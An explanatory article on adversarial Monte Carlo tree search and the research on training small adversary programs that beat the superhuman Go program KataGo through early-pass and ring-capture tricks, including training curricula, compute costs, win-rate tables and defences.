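# Adversarial Monte Carlo tree search and the attacks on superhuman Go programs

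## KataGo, tree search and attacks on a fixed opponent

Adversarial Monte Carlo tree search (A-MCTS) plans moves in a two-player game against one known opponent. Ordinary game-tree search assumes the opponent will reply with good moves, while A-MCTS predicts the replies by running a copy of the opponent, using either its quick first choice of move or its whole search. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023, first released in 2022) introduced the method and used it to train Go programs against KataGo, then the strongest Go program open to the public. A program trained only to beat another is called the *adversary*, and the program it attacks is the *victim*. The best adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings far beyond human strength, mostly by luring it into losing a large ring of stones, but it loses to amateurs.

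### The rules of Go that matter here

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty point of a 19×19 grid. An empty point next to a stone is a *liberty*. Connected stones of one colour share their liberties, and a group that loses its last liberty is captured and removed from the board. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game.

People and computers score the game differently. People usually stop early, agree on which stones are "dead" (unable to escape capture if play went on), and remove those before counting. Computer matches need a rule that doesn't depend on agreement. They usually use the Tromp-Taylor rules, which Tromp sets out in ten lines in *The game of Go*. A player scores one point for each of her stones on the board, plus one for each empty point from which a path of empty points leads only to her colour. Every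 stone still on the board therefore counts as alive. If White has walled off a corner with one doomed black stone inside it, human players would remove the stone and score the corner for White. Under Tromp-Taylor, the empty points in that corner lead to both colours, so they count for neither player until White plays the moves needed to capture the stone.

Wang and colleagues used KataGo's slightly gentler version of the rules. Before scoring, this version removes enemy stones from areas surrounded by "pass-alive" groups, which the other side could not capture with any sequence of moves. White also gets 6.5 points for moving second. They switched off the optional settings that make KataGo follow human customs. KataGo's losses under these rules were in a game it had trained to play, since its training used a random mix of rule sets in which no other was more common.

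### How KataGo learns and chooses a move

KataGo follows the method of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi purely by playing itself. It starts from random play and sees no human games (Wu, 2019, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*). A single neural network takes the board position as input and produces two outputs used to choose moves. The *policy head* gives a probability for each possible next move, and the *value head* estimates who will win. Other outputs, such as a forecast of which player will own each point at the end of the game, are used only to speed up learning.

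During training the program plays itself, using a tree search to improve on the policy head's first guess. Training then pulls the policy head towards the moves the search favoured, and the value head towards the actual result. The basic loss is

$$L = a\,\log\frac{1}{p} \;+\; \sum_m \pi(m)\,\log\frac{1}{\hat\pi(m)} \;+\; b\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the value head gave to the actual result (win or loss), so the first term is large when the forecast was badly wrong. $\pi(m)$ is the share of the search that went to move $m$, and $\hat\pi(m)$ is the policy head's probability for it. The last term keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. Search usually improves on the raw guess, so each round supplies a slightly better target than the one before. But the network learns only about the kinds of position its own games reach.

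Wu's first full training run took 19 days on fewer than 30 Nvidia V100 chips. Volunteers later continued the training, and Wang and colleagues estimate that their main target, a 2022 network they call Latest, took at least 15,881 V100 GPU-days to train (a GPU-day is one chip running for one day).

The search itself, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each step, or playout, starts at the current position and walks down the tree, choosing a move at every node, until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. It adds that position, the network evaluates it, and the new estimate feeds into the averages of every position above it. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, a walk that stands at position $x$ in tree $T$ goes next to the child

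$$
\begin{cases}
\arg\max_c \;\; \bar V_T(c) + \alpha\,\hat\pi_T(x)[c]\,\dfrac{\sqrt{S_T(x)-1}}{1+S_T(c)} & \text{at one's own turn,}\\[2ex]
\arg\min_c \;\; \bar V_T(c) - \alpha\,\hat\pi_T(x)[c]\,\dfrac{\sqrt{S_T(x)-1}}{1+S_T(c)} & \text{at the opponent's turn.}
\end{cases}
$$

- $\bar V_T(c)$ is the average value estimate over $c$ and everything below it in the tree, always from the point of view of the player doing the search.
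- $\hat\pi_T(x)[c]$ is the probability the policy head gives, at $x$, to the move that leads to $c$.
- $S_T(x)$ and $S_T(c)$ are the numbers of positions in the tree at and below $x$ and $c$.
- $\alpha$ is a constant that sets how much the search explores.

The second term is an exploration bonus. It is large for moves that have a high policy probability and that the search has barely tried, and it shrinks as the search tries them. For example, with $\alpha = 1.1$, there might be two moves to compare at one's own turn. The first has an average value of 0.60, a policy probability of 0.8 and 90 positions in its subtree, including the position it leads to. The second has an average value of 0.55, a policy probability of 0.2 and 10 positions in its subtree. Their totals are about 0.70 and 0.75, so the next playout goes to the second move despite its lower average. A child not yet in the tree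 has no average, so KataGo uses the parent's average minus a small penalty.

After the last playout, the program picks a move with probability proportional to $S_T(c)^{1/\tau}$. At a low temperature $\tau$, it nearly always picks the move that the search tried most. The number of playouts the program uses to choose one move is called its *visits*. Playing "without search" means taking moves directly from the policy head.

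A-MCTS changes the second line of the rule. At the opponent's turns, ordinary MCTS looks for the reply that is worst for the searcher, as judged by the searcher's own value and policy heads. It therefore assumes that the opponent plays well by the searcher's standards. This assumption is right in self-play, where the opponent is the same program, but it can mislead against anyone else, and it particularly handicaps a player who wants to set traps. If a move works only because this opponent will answer it badly, the search concentrates on the good answer and rates the trap as worthless.

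### How strong KataGo is

Wang and colleagues estimate that Latest without search has a rating of about 2,738, the level of a weak professional, on the Elo scale of a website that ranks professional players. A 400-point gap on this scale means odds of roughly ten to one in favor of the stronger player. With 8 visits per move, they estimate its rating at about 3,063, within the world's top 500. They consider it superhuman beyond 128 visits. At 512 visits, its estimated rating is about 4,500, compared with 3,845 for the top human at the time.

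These figures come from a chain of comparisons, not from games between Latest and professionals. The chain begins with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, which won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. The authors infer that ELF would beat the best living player at least 90% of the time, which gives it a rating of 4,245 points at 80,000 visits. They rate a later version of ELF 150 points higher and treat the best network in Wu's original paper as equal to that version. Cutting that network from 80,000 visits to 1,600 lowers its rating by about 834 points. Latest without search is rated another 823 points lower, because it won only 27 of 3,200 games against the network at 1,600 visits.

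Every link assumes that strength is transitive, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A beats C by a predictable margin. That is an awkward assumption in a paper whose main result is a failure of transitivity, but it is probably safe enough among ordinary programs of one family. A rougher check agrees with the estimates at the low end, since bots running a slightly older KataGo network without search ranked alongside top-100 European players on the Go server KGS. The paper's main text calls the no-search network "competitive with top professionals", a stronger claim than its own appendix supports. At the high end, the 97% figure comes from games in which KataGo used 4,096 visits, and KataGo would still be superhuman at that setting even if its estimated rating were several hundred points too high.

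### What the attacker may do, and what counts as an exploit

The setting is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The victim's network stays frozen while the adversary trains, as it would in a finished product. The attacker has *gray-box access*, meaning it can run the victim's network on any position but can't see the weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this level of access.

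The adversary can only place stones or pass, like any other player. Most earlier attacks on game-playing networks tampered with the input instead. Lan and colleagues (2022), for example, added two well-chosen moves to the board and made KataGo blunder when it searched with fewer than 50 visits. Wang and colleagues object that an attacker who can dictate the opponent's moves has easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

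A high win rate against a frozen victim has a precise meaning in game theory. The *exploitability* of a player $v$ is

$$\text{expl}(v) = \max_a u(a,v) - u^*,$$

where $u(a,v)$ is the expected payoff of opponent $a$ against $v$, and $u^*$ is the minimax value, the payoff that perfect play by both sides would give. The maximising opponent is the *best response* to $v$. Nobody can compute it for Go, which has around $10^{172}$ possible states, but no actual adversary can do better than the best response, so whatever an adversary achieves is a lower bound. Count a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and let the players take Black equally often. By symmetry $u^*$ is then one half, and a win rate of 97% means an exploitability of at least 0.47 out of a possible 0.5. The bound works in one direction only: a failed attack does not show that a player is safe.

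The bound also does not distinguish a trick from better play overall. A much stronger Go player would beat KataGo 97% of the time too, and training KataGo for longer might produce one. Wang and colleagues say they would hesitate to call that an attack. They therefore track how much compute the adversary uses in training and in play, and they look for *non-transitivity*, a circle of results as in rock-paper-scissors. KataGo beats strong humans, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary. One author, a Go novice, beat both of the paper's main adversaries. The stronger of them also played more than 2,300 games against the public on KGS and was ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's grade.

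In the games against humans, the adversary still used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies, so its model of the opponent was wrong. The paper conjectures that a correct model would not have helped much, since the adversary's attacks transfer poorly even between KataGo networks. That seems likely, but the paper does not test it.

There were decent reasons to expect no such circle at KataGo's level. Self-play already pits a program against an opponent looking for weaknesses, so it should have found the easy exploits long ago, and idealised versions of it provably converge to unexploitable play. Czarnecki and colleagues had also argued in 2020 that real games such as Go become more transitive as skill rises.

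### Earlier attacks on fixed opponents

The threat model comes from *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019), which attacked simulated robots. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. The adversarial blocker never stands up but collapses into a contorted heap, and the runner fails to cross the line in 86% of games, compared with 47% against a normal blocker. The attack works through what the runner sees, since a version of the runner that couldn't see its opponent's position beat the same adversary 99% of the time. The adversaries trained for 20 million time steps, under 3% of their victims' training. In a sumo game where falling over loses at once, the attack worked well against one victim but did worse than ordinary opponents against two others.

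These experiments rest on a simple reduction. With the victim's policy $\pi_v$ frozen, the victim becomes part of the environment, and the two-player game turns into a single-player problem with transitions

$$T_\alpha(s,a_\alpha) = T(s,a_\alpha,a_v), \qquad a_v \sim \pi_v(\cdot \mid s),$$

where $s$ is the current state, $a_\alpha$ and $a_v$ are the two players' actions, and $T$ gives the next state under the rules of the game. Gleave and colleagues could observe only the actions their victims took. They did not know $T_\alpha$, so their adversaries had to learn by trial and error. In Go the attacker knows the rules exactly, and gray-box access supplies $\pi_v$ for any position, which makes it possible to look ahead.

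Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) took the same step in *Approximate Exploitability* to measure how exploitable a fixed player is. They train an approximate best response to that player and report the best response's winnings as a lower bound on exploitability. Their search takes the opponent's moves from the opponent's own policy, and it also handles games with hidden information, such as poker. In games small enough to solve exactly, it recovered most of what a true best response would win, usually 95% or more.

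In Go, the attacker faced two AlphaZero replicas that played with 800 search steps per move, while its own search queried only their policy heads. At first it won about 20% of its games against one replica and 40% against the other. The less exploitable replica won only 23% of its games against the other, so playing strength was a poor guide to how well a replica resisted attack. The attacker did much better with a curriculum that raised the victim's search in stages from 1 step to 800. Its win rate is given in the text as "around 90%", but Wang and colleagues read the accompanying plot as 90% against the replica without search and 65% at 800 visits.

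Both methods freeze the victim, use its policy head in the attacker's search, train in the AlphaZero style and make the victim search more as the attacker improves. Wang and colleagues describe the other work as concurrent and say their main contribution is the experiments. Their curriculum also moves through successively later versions of KataGo's network, and they found their strongest attack by patching the first weakness and attacking again. The larger difference is in the victims. The AlphaZero replica is proprietary and has no record against humans, and Wang and colleagues' indirect estimates of its strength at 800 visits range from the world's top 300 to slightly superhuman. KataGo is public, so anyone can check the result, and they tested their attack on it at up to 10 million visits per move.

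## How the search predicts the victim's replies

A-MCTS grows its tree like ordinary MCTS, adding one position per playout, and the adversary still uses its own network to choose its own moves. It differs only in how it handles the victim's turns. Wang and colleagues built three versions. A-MCTS-S takes the victim's reply from the victim's policy head, A-MCTS-S++ uses a more careful reading of the policy head, and A-MCTS-R runs the victim's complete search. They also proposed A-MCTS-VM, which would use a separate network trained to predict the victim. They trained both of their main adversaries with A-MCTS-S, the simplest version, and used A-MCTS-R mostly to find out how much the attack would gain from better predictions.

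### Sampling from the policy head

Suppose a playout of A-MCTS-S has walked down to position $x$ in tree $T$. Its next step is

$$
\begin{cases}
\arg\max_c \;\; \bar V^{A}_T(c) + \alpha\,\hat\pi_T(x)[c]\,\dfrac{\sqrt{S^{A}_T(x)-1}}{1+S^{A}_T(c)} & \text{at the adversary's turn,}\\[2ex]
\text{a random draw from } \pi^v_T(x) & \text{at the victim's turn.}
\end{cases}
$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the adversary's policy head and $\pi^v$ is the victim's. If the victim's policy head gives a move a 30% probability, then about 30% of the playouts that reach $x$ continue with that move, regardless of how good the move is for the adversary.

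The superscript $A$ marks a second change. Ordinary MCTS counts every position in a subtree equally, while A-MCTS-S gives each position a weight:

$$
w(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if it is the adversary's turn at } x,\\ 1 & \text{if the game is over at } x,\\ 0 & \text{if it is the victim's turn and the game is not over.}\end{cases}
$$

$S^A_T(c)$ is the sum of the weights at and below $c$, and $\bar V^A_T(c)$ is the average of the value estimates at those positions, using the same weights. For example, the tree might hold 41 unfinished positions at and below one of the adversary's candidate moves, with the victim to play in 21 of them. Ordinary MCTS would count all 41. A-MCTS-S counts only the 20 where the adversary is to play, and averages their value estimates.

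Wang and colleagues don't give a reason for ignoring the other 21, but their training method suggests one. The adversary learns only from its own turns, so its value head has never trained on positions where the victim is about to move. Leaving those positions out also saves computation, since each position then needs only one of the two networks.

After the last playout, the adversary draws its actual move with probability proportional to $S^A_T(c)^{1/\tau}$. This is the same rule as in ordinary MCTS, but with weighted counts instead of visit counts. If two candidates have weighted counts of 200 and 100, their probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3 at a temperature of $\tau = 1$, and 4/5 and 1/5 at $\tau = 0.5$.

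With many playouts, the value of a position where the victim is to move approaches an average over the victim's likely replies $r$:

$$\bar V^A \approx \sum_r \pi^v(r)\,V(r), \qquad \text{whereas ordinary MCTS approaches } \min_r V(r).$$

If $\pi^v$ describes the victim exactly, this is the right quantity to maximise, because a fixed victim turns the game into a single-player problem. The search in *Approximate Exploitability* finds a true best response under the same condition.

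### A trap with one good reply

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the adversary chooses between two moves. One sets a trap that wins unless the victim finds the single reply that refutes it, and the victim's policy head gives that reply a probability of 5%. The other is a safe move that wins 10% of the time.

If the adversary's network can recognise the refutation, ordinary MCTS soon sends nearly every playout to it. The value of the trap falls towards 0, and the search picks the safe move. A-MCTS-S sends only one playout in twenty to the refutation, so it values the trap at

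$$0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 0 = 0.95$$

and picks the trap. Against a victim that plays straight from its policy head, this estimate is correct, and the adversary wins more than nine times as often as it would with the safe move.

If the victim instead searches before it moves, and its search finds the refutation 99% of the time, the trap's true value is 0.01. A-MCTS-S still values the trap at 0.95, because nothing inside the adversary's tree has changed, so the adversary chooses it over the safe move, which has a 10% chance of winning. More playouts don't help, since they only bring the estimate closer to 0.95. A-MCTS-R would run the victim's search inside the tree, arrive at about 0.01 and choose the safe move.

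This limitation applies to any search that relies on a model of the opponent. *Know your Enemy* (2023), a study of tree search in the video game Pommerman, notes that such a search cannot converge to the best strategy if the model and the real opponent differ. Its opponent models are deterministic, so the search considers only the predicted reply. A-MCTS-S is less restricted, because it tries every reply in proportion to its probability. As an alternative, the study lets the search explore all the moves of one selected opponent, guided by the searcher's own policy. For that opponent, this mostly restores the assumption that A-MCTS was meant to remove.

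In practice, the error may matter less than the example suggests. The adversary only has to rank its moves correctly. Even if 0.95 is far too optimistic, the trap is still the better choice as long as the victim's search misses the refutation more than 10% of the time. Also, most playouts stop long before the end of the game, and the value at the last position comes from the adversary's value head, which was trained on the results of actual games against the victim. If the victim searched in those games, the training data included traps that failed against search, and the value estimates probably reflect this even though the sampled replies don't.

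### More accurate models and what they cost

A-MCTS-S is slightly wrong even about a victim that doesn't search. When KataGo plays without search, and at the starting position of any search, it runs its network on several rotated or reflected copies of the board and averages the results:

$$\hat\pi_{\text{root}} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} g^{-1} \circ \hat\pi \circ g .$$

$G$ is a random subset of the eight symmetries of a square. Each $g$ transforms the board, and $g^{-1}$ maps the resulting move probabilities back to the original orientation. A-MCTS-S evaluates the policy head once per simulated reply. A-MCTS-S++ copies the victim's averaging over $G$, which can require up to eight times as much computation per reply.

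At each of the victim's turns in the tree, A-MCTS-R starts a new search with the victim's network. If this inner search uses the same number of visits and the same settings as the real victim, it models the victim perfectly, although the victim's actual move can still differ from the simulated one because both involve chance. According to Wang and colleagues, A-MCTS-R requires the computation of A-MCTS-S multiplied by the victim's number of visits, in both training and play.

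A-MCTS-VM would fine-tune a copy of the victim's network to predict the moves that the victim, with its search, plays against the adversary. KataGo's policy head was already trained to imitate KataGo's search, but on ordinary self-play positions. The fine-tuned copy would learn from the strange positions the adversary creates, so it might predict the victim better there. It would take no more compute to run than A-MCTS-S, and the extra training is modest. But the attacker needs the victim's weights to make the copy, and gray-box access doesn't include them. Starting from a random network would avoid this problem but require a great many games, since other researchers have needed tens of millions of time steps to imitate much simpler simulated-control policies. Wang and colleagues report no results for A-MCTS-VM.

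| Variant | How it picks the victim's reply | Cost of one simulated reply | Role in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MCTS-S | Draws from the policy head | One network evaluation | Trained both main adversaries |
| A-MCTS-S++ | Draws from the policy head, averaged over board symmetries | Up to 8 evaluations | Some test games |
| A-MCTS-R | Runs the victim's search | As many evaluations as the victim has visits | Tests of a better model |
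| A-MCTS-VM | Draws from a network fine-tuned to predict the victim | One evaluation, plus extra training | Proposal only |

The adversary normally uses 600 visits per move. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, a follow-up by many of the same researchers, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) estimate that roughly half of these visits call the victim's network and the rest call the adversary's own. One evaluation of the adversary's network takes about $7 \times 10^8$ operations, compared with $3.3 \times 10^{10}$ for Latest, so about 98% of the computation in A-MCTS-S goes into predicting the victim. A 600-visit move therefore takes about as much computation as 300 visits by Latest. At 4,096 visits, Latest uses more than ten times as much computation per move as the adversary.

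With A-MCTS-R, 300 inner searches for a 4,096-visit victim would need about 1.2 million evaluations of the victim's network for a single move. The stronger of the two main adversaries played about a million training games, which helps explain why Wang and colleagues trained with A-MCTS-S instead.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes both this attack and the one in *Approximate Exploitability* as dependent on compute-heavy tree search, and contrasts them with MADRID, a method that needs no training to find situations in which a player fails. The criticism is fair for training, where generating games takes most of the compute. But during play, the adversary's search uses little compute compared with the programs it beats, and MADRID doesn't train an opponent that can bring about the difficult situations it finds.

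### What a better model is worth

The pass-adversary, the first of the two main adversaries, shows the clearest gain from a better model of the victim. It wins by getting KataGo to pass too early, and it trained only against victims that didn't search. Using A-MCTS-S with 200 visits, it won all 160 test games when Latest didn't search, but only 15.3% of games when Latest used 8 visits. Wang and colleagues then switched the same network to A-MCTS-R, still with 200 visits, and its win rate against Latest with 8 visits rose to 87.8%.

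A-MCTS-R also uses more computation, which could have explained part of its gain. To check, Wang and colleagues gave A-MCTS-S more visits, but its win rate didn't improve. So most of the difference probably comes from more accurate predictions. In the earlier example, the adversary had been setting traps that worked against the policy head but failed against even a very short search, and A-MCTS-R could identify the ones that would still work.

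At 16 victim visits, A-MCTS-R won only 8% of games. Its predictions of the victim were still as good as possible, so they can't explain the losses. More likely, KataGo with 16 visits usually recognizes that passing would lose. According to *Pass attack*, a page on the researchers' website, this adversary works only up to around 8 visits and loses when the victim plays the game out. A-MCTS-R therefore helps distinguish an adversary that mispredicts its victim from a victim that no longer makes the mistake. It isn't a perfect test, because the adversary's network had trained only against a victim without search, and further training might have found a version of the trick that works at 16 visits.

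The second main adversary, the cyclic-adversary, captures large rings of stones and works against victims that search much more. Wang and colleagues tested two stages of its training:

- An older version had trained for 498 million steps, against victims with at most 256 visits. Playing with 200 visits of its own, it won every game with A-MCTS-R, in samples of 90 games, and did worse with A-MCTS-S++.
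- The final version had trained for 545 million steps, against victims with up to 131,072 visits. A-MCTS-R gave it no improvement against victims with up to 128 visits, beyond which the test became too expensive.

The second result is partly a ceiling effect, because the final version did so well with A-MCTS-S at these settings that a better model of the victim could add little. The adversary's extra training may also have partly made up for the weaker model. After many games against victims that search heavily, its policy head would favour traps that work despite search, and its value head would rate other traps lower. A-MCTS-S would still sample the replies of a player without search, but the adversary would mostly be choosing among moves for which this makes no difference.

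The final version also gained nothing from A-MCTS-S++ in games against a 4,096-visit victim. Its win rate was highest with 128 to 600 visits of its own, and using more than 600 didn't help and may have hurt. These comparisons used about 150 games per setting. Wang and colleagues conclude that the adversary's strategy doesn't benefit from looking further ahead. Another possible reason is that a longer search with a wrong model relies more on the wrong replies and less on what the value head learned from games against the real victim. An A-MCTS-R run with more adversary visits would help decide between these explanations, but it would take an extremely large amount of compute against a 4,096-visit victim.

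### Simulating a small part of the victim's search

A-MCTS-R doesn't have to copy the victim's whole search. Wang and colleagues looked at 50 games between the final cyclic-adversary and a victim with a million visits per move. The adversary lost nine of them. In five of the nine, a Go expert on the team found that it had reached a winning position, with a ring of the victim's stones already trapped, before a mistake let the victim break out. (They describe the search in what appear to be the same games as A-MCTS-S in one place and A-MCTS-S++ in another. Given how similarly the two perform, this probably matters little.)

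For each of these five games, they took the last position in which the adversary could still force a win and ran A-MCTS-R with different amounts of simulated victim search. With one simulated visit, which amounts to A-MCTS-S, the adversary repeated its losing move in all five positions. It first found a correct move with 10 visits in two positions, 100 in a third, 10,000 in the fourth and 100,000 in the fifth. In each position, it also found a correct move at every higher setting.

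Even a crude imitation of the victim's search, with one ten-thousandth of the visits, can therefore fix some mistakes. Wang and colleagues estimate that simulating 100 visits would add about $600 \times 100 = 60{,}000$ visits to each of the adversary's moves. That is only 6% of the number the victim itself uses, and it is probably an overestimate, since only about half of the 600 visits fall on the victim's turns. Wang and colleagues recommend such partial simulation for future attacks on programs that search heavily.

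The five positions can't show how much the overall win rate would rise. If the adversary had gone on to win all five games, its record would have improved from 41 wins in 50 games to 46. But the team picked positions where the simpler search, A-MCTS-S, had failed, so the test couldn't reveal any positions that A-MCTS-S gets right and A-MCTS-R might get wrong.

Full games are a fairer test. In a small experiment, Wang and colleagues played a weaker version of the adversary, with 128 visits, against a victim with 8,192. The win rate tended to rise with the number of simulated visits, though not at every step. This is encouraging for partial simulation, but the evidence is limited because each setting had only 48 games. With so few games, chance alone would typically move a win rate near one half by about seven percentage points.

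### How much the search adds to the trained network

Tseng and colleagues also tested the adversary without search, having it choose moves directly from its own policy head. One of their later adversaries, using A-MCTS with 600 visits, wins 81% of its games against a hardened version of KataGo that uses 512 visits. Without search, the same adversary wins 13%.

This adversary and two others do much worse when their victims get more visits, and in the main tests all three used slightly more visits than the victim, so they might have won simply by searching more. Tseng and colleagues tested this by holding the victims at 512 visits and cutting the adversaries' search. Without any search, the three won between 13% and 29% of their games. With 64 visits, they won between 55% and 91%, and the best of them did as well as it had with 600 visits.

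At 64 visits per move, each adversary calls the victim's network only about 32 times, while the victim calls it up to 512 times. All three adversaries still win more than half their games. Even a 13% win rate is remarkable for a tiny network playing a superhuman opponent without look-ahead. The network evidently accounts for much of the attack's success by itself, and a short search makes the attack far more reliable.

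These figures don't measure everything that A-MCTS contributes. An adversary's policy head learns by imitating the moves that A-MCTS chose during training, so an adversary playing "without search" still benefits from earlier searches. The test also compares A-MCTS with no search, so it doesn't separate the value of looking ahead from the value of predicting this particular opponent. Separating them would require testing the same network with ordinary MCTS and the same number of visits. The best evidence that the predictions matter is still the pass-adversary's rise from 15.3% to 87.8%, where only the model of the victim changed.

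## Training the adversary and the two weaknesses it found

Wang and colleagues train an adversary much as Wu trained KataGo, except that the adversary plays against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, and learns only from positions where it was its turn to move. They call this *victim-play*. Training on the victim's moves as well would teach the adversary to imitate KataGo rather than exploit it.

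The adversary's network has 6 blocks (a block is a repeated group of layers), compared with 40 for Latest. Wang and colleagues don't explain this choice. It saves little compute, since most of the compute goes to running the victim, but a network this small is unlikely to win by becoming the better all-round player. The adversary uses 600 visits per move, roughly what KataGo used in its own training.

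The adversary's network starts from random weights. Gray-box access rules out copying the victim's weights, and Wang and colleagues also wanted the adversary to look for weaknesses instead of refining good Go. But a random network loses almost every game against a strong one, so it learns very little from wins and losses at first. KataGo's extra training targets help because even a lost game shows which player ended up owning each point.

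The adversary also starts against easier opponents. Its *curriculum* is a sequence of increasingly strong victims, and the longer of the two curricula had 28 stages. It began with a 6-block network from early in KataGo's training, playing without search, and went through ten later networks up to Latest. The network then stayed the same while the victim's visits roughly doubled at each stage until they reached 131,072. The adversary moved up when it won more than 50% of its games, or 75% once Latest was using 2 or more visits. Wang and colleagues give no reason for the higher threshold. Tseng and colleagues, who later used similar thresholds, note that games against victims with few visits take little compute and that success against them tends to carry over to longer searches.

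### A pass that loses the game

The first training run used only victims without search. It took 20.4 GPU-days, or 0.13% of the compute that went into Latest, and produced the pass-adversary, which won 1,047 of 1,048 games against Latest without search.

According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary takes a small territory in one corner, leaves the rest of the board to KataGo and scatters weak stones there. KataGo could easily capture most of them, but it passes before doing so. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. The adversary's corner counts in full, but the stray stones prevent KataGo from scoring most of its much larger area.

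In a sample of 250 games, Latest passed and lost 247 times, and won the three games in which it didn't pass. After its last move, it always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and predicted a win by about 135 points on average, but it was one move away from losing by an average of 86. The adversary's far smaller network predicted the results almost perfectly, so such positions aren't inherently hard for a neural network to judge. Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo misjudged them because they look so unlike those in its self-play games.

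One could object that KataGo had really won, since human players would have removed the stray stones as dead, and that it may have passed because it had learned to play like a human. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off its human-style settings and the network receives the rules in force as part of its input. KataGo's creator, David Wu, told them that between a few percent and 20% of its training games used these rules, depending on which small variations one counts. A commenter in *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, an online discussion of the attack, adds that KataGo's version of the rules differs from plain Tromp-Taylor only in when a player should pass.

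The reply seems right, but the weakness is shallow. An older KataGo network without search lost every game to a program that placed stones at random and passed when that would win. Latest was harder to beat this way. The best of several simple attacks won 45% of its games as White and almost none as Black. With 32 visits, Latest was safe even from the pass-adversary.

### Forbidding the early pass

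Wang and colleagues then patched the victim with a hard-coded rule, the *pass-alive defence*. After each search, the program rules out passing unless its only remaining legal moves are inside its own pass-alive territory, roughly the area enclosed by its uncapturable groups. The patch also stops the program from playing inside that territory, where it might otherwise fill in its own liberties until its stones died. The pass-adversary lost all 1,600 test games against the patched Latest.

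The patch weakened Latest only slightly in ordinary play. The defended version won 456 of 1,000 games against the undefended one when neither used search, and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits.

But the defense created a new weakness. In a *seki*, two opposing groups are positioned so that whoever moves first loses stones, and passing is often the right move. In one such position, Black was ahead, and the undefended Latest passed and won by 8.5 points. The defended version wasn't allowed to pass, so it played into the seki and lost by 25.5. An adversary that started from the weights of an early KataGo network learned to set up this situation repeatedly, but it lost to the undefended Latest. An attack trained against the patched program therefore has to be tested on the original too.

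### Capturing a ring of stones

Starting again from random weights, the same method found a much more serious weakness in the defended victim. The result, the cyclic-adversary, targets *cyclic groups*, which are connected stones that form a closed loop around other stones. Kellin Pelrine, an expert amateur on the team, annotated a typical game in which the defended Latest played Black with 1,600 visits:

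1. White (the adversary) opened badly, and by move 9 Black put its own chance of winning above 90%. At move 20, White began to build a small square group that any good player would consider dead.
2. Black surrounded this inner group, and the surrounding stones linked up into a loop.
3. At move 74, White began using the "dead" stones to help encircle the loop. This took more than 100 moves, and Black did little to prevent it.
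4. Until move 189, Black could have saved the loop with a move that someone who had played for a few months might find. After that there was no escape. White won by 83.5 points.

A human player would normally capture the inner stones, which have few liberties, before the encirclement is complete. KataGo usually remains over 99% confident of winning until shortly before the adversary captures its group, often until the move before. In another game on *Adversarial policies in Go*, the victim's estimated chance of winning was 91% at move 248, under 1% at move 250 and over 99% at move 254. It swung three more times before the adversary captured the group at move 273.

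The table gives the final adversary's results, always with 600 visits of its own.

| Victim | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Defended Latest | No search | 1,048 of 1,048 (100%) |
| Latest | No search | 1,000 of 1,000 (100%) |
| Defended Latest | 4,096 | 1,007 of 1,052 (95.7%) |
| Latest | 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 (97.3%) |
| Latest | 1 million | 41 of 50 (82%) |
| Latest | 10 million | 36 of 50 (72%) |

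The adversary does at least as well against the undefended program, so it isn't exploiting a side effect of the patch. The ten-million-visit result is less certain than the others. It comes from 50 games, so the true win rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 83%. The victim also ran 1,024 search threads so that games would finish in a reasonable time, and more threads generally mean weaker play for the same number of visits. The million-visit games used only 10 threads, so this effect is much smaller there.

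Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, which Wang and colleagues put at 14% of the compute used to train Latest. Tseng and colleagues revise the estimate for Latest from at least 15,881 to 21,681 GPU-days, mainly because KataGo's later training used larger networks and longer searches. This lowers the adversary's share to about 10%. Most of the adversary's compute went to running victims with many visits near the end of the curriculum. It played less than 2% as many training games as Latest. An earlier version, trained for 1,206 GPU-days, already won 94% of its games against the defended Latest with 4,096 visits.

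### How the strategy changed during training

Pelrine looked at sample games from throughout the adversary's training and found no consistent strategy in the earliest ones. By about 220 million training steps, the adversary was getting the victim to build a huge group with few liberties, surrounded by many single stones that the victim could capture at once. The victim didn't protect the group as it ran out of liberties, and often filled one of the last two itself to keep its stones connected. The group was sometimes a loop but usually wasn't. This strategy worked against Latest without search but almost never when Latest used 4,096 visits.

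Surprisingly, the adversary was now doing worse against the weakest victim in the curriculum. That early network often made unnecessary defensive moves when it was far ahead, as human beginners do, and some of these moves happened to save the group. Pelrine doubts that the network was any better at detecting the danger.

From about 270 million steps, the adversary mostly attacked loops, but it struggled against victims that used search until nearly 500 million. Wang and colleagues think this was because the victim's last chance to save the group came too close to the capture. A search can easily look ahead the move or two between them. Successful attacks against 4,096 visits seemed to need a gap of at least three moves, and the adversary learned to produce longer gaps late in training.

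### Longer search as a defence

The adversary's win rates in the table fall as KataGo searches more, possibly for two reasons. KataGo may judge loops better with more search, but the adversary also predicts its victim's replies without search, so its predictions get worse as the victim's visits increase. To separate these effects, Pelrine picked ten positions from games that a 1,600-visit victim had lost, each at the victim's last chance to win. Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo more visits in those positions. It preferred a winning move in two at 5,000 visits, five at 50,000 and eight at 500,000.

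These positions came from an adversary that had trained only against victims with up to 256 visits. The final adversary's traps are harder to detect. In 25 of its wins against the ten-million-visit victim, the gap between the last chance and the capture averaged 8.4 moves, compared with 6.4 in 25 of the earlier adversary's wins against a 1,600-visit victim. A longer gap means KataGo has to search deeper to find the capture.

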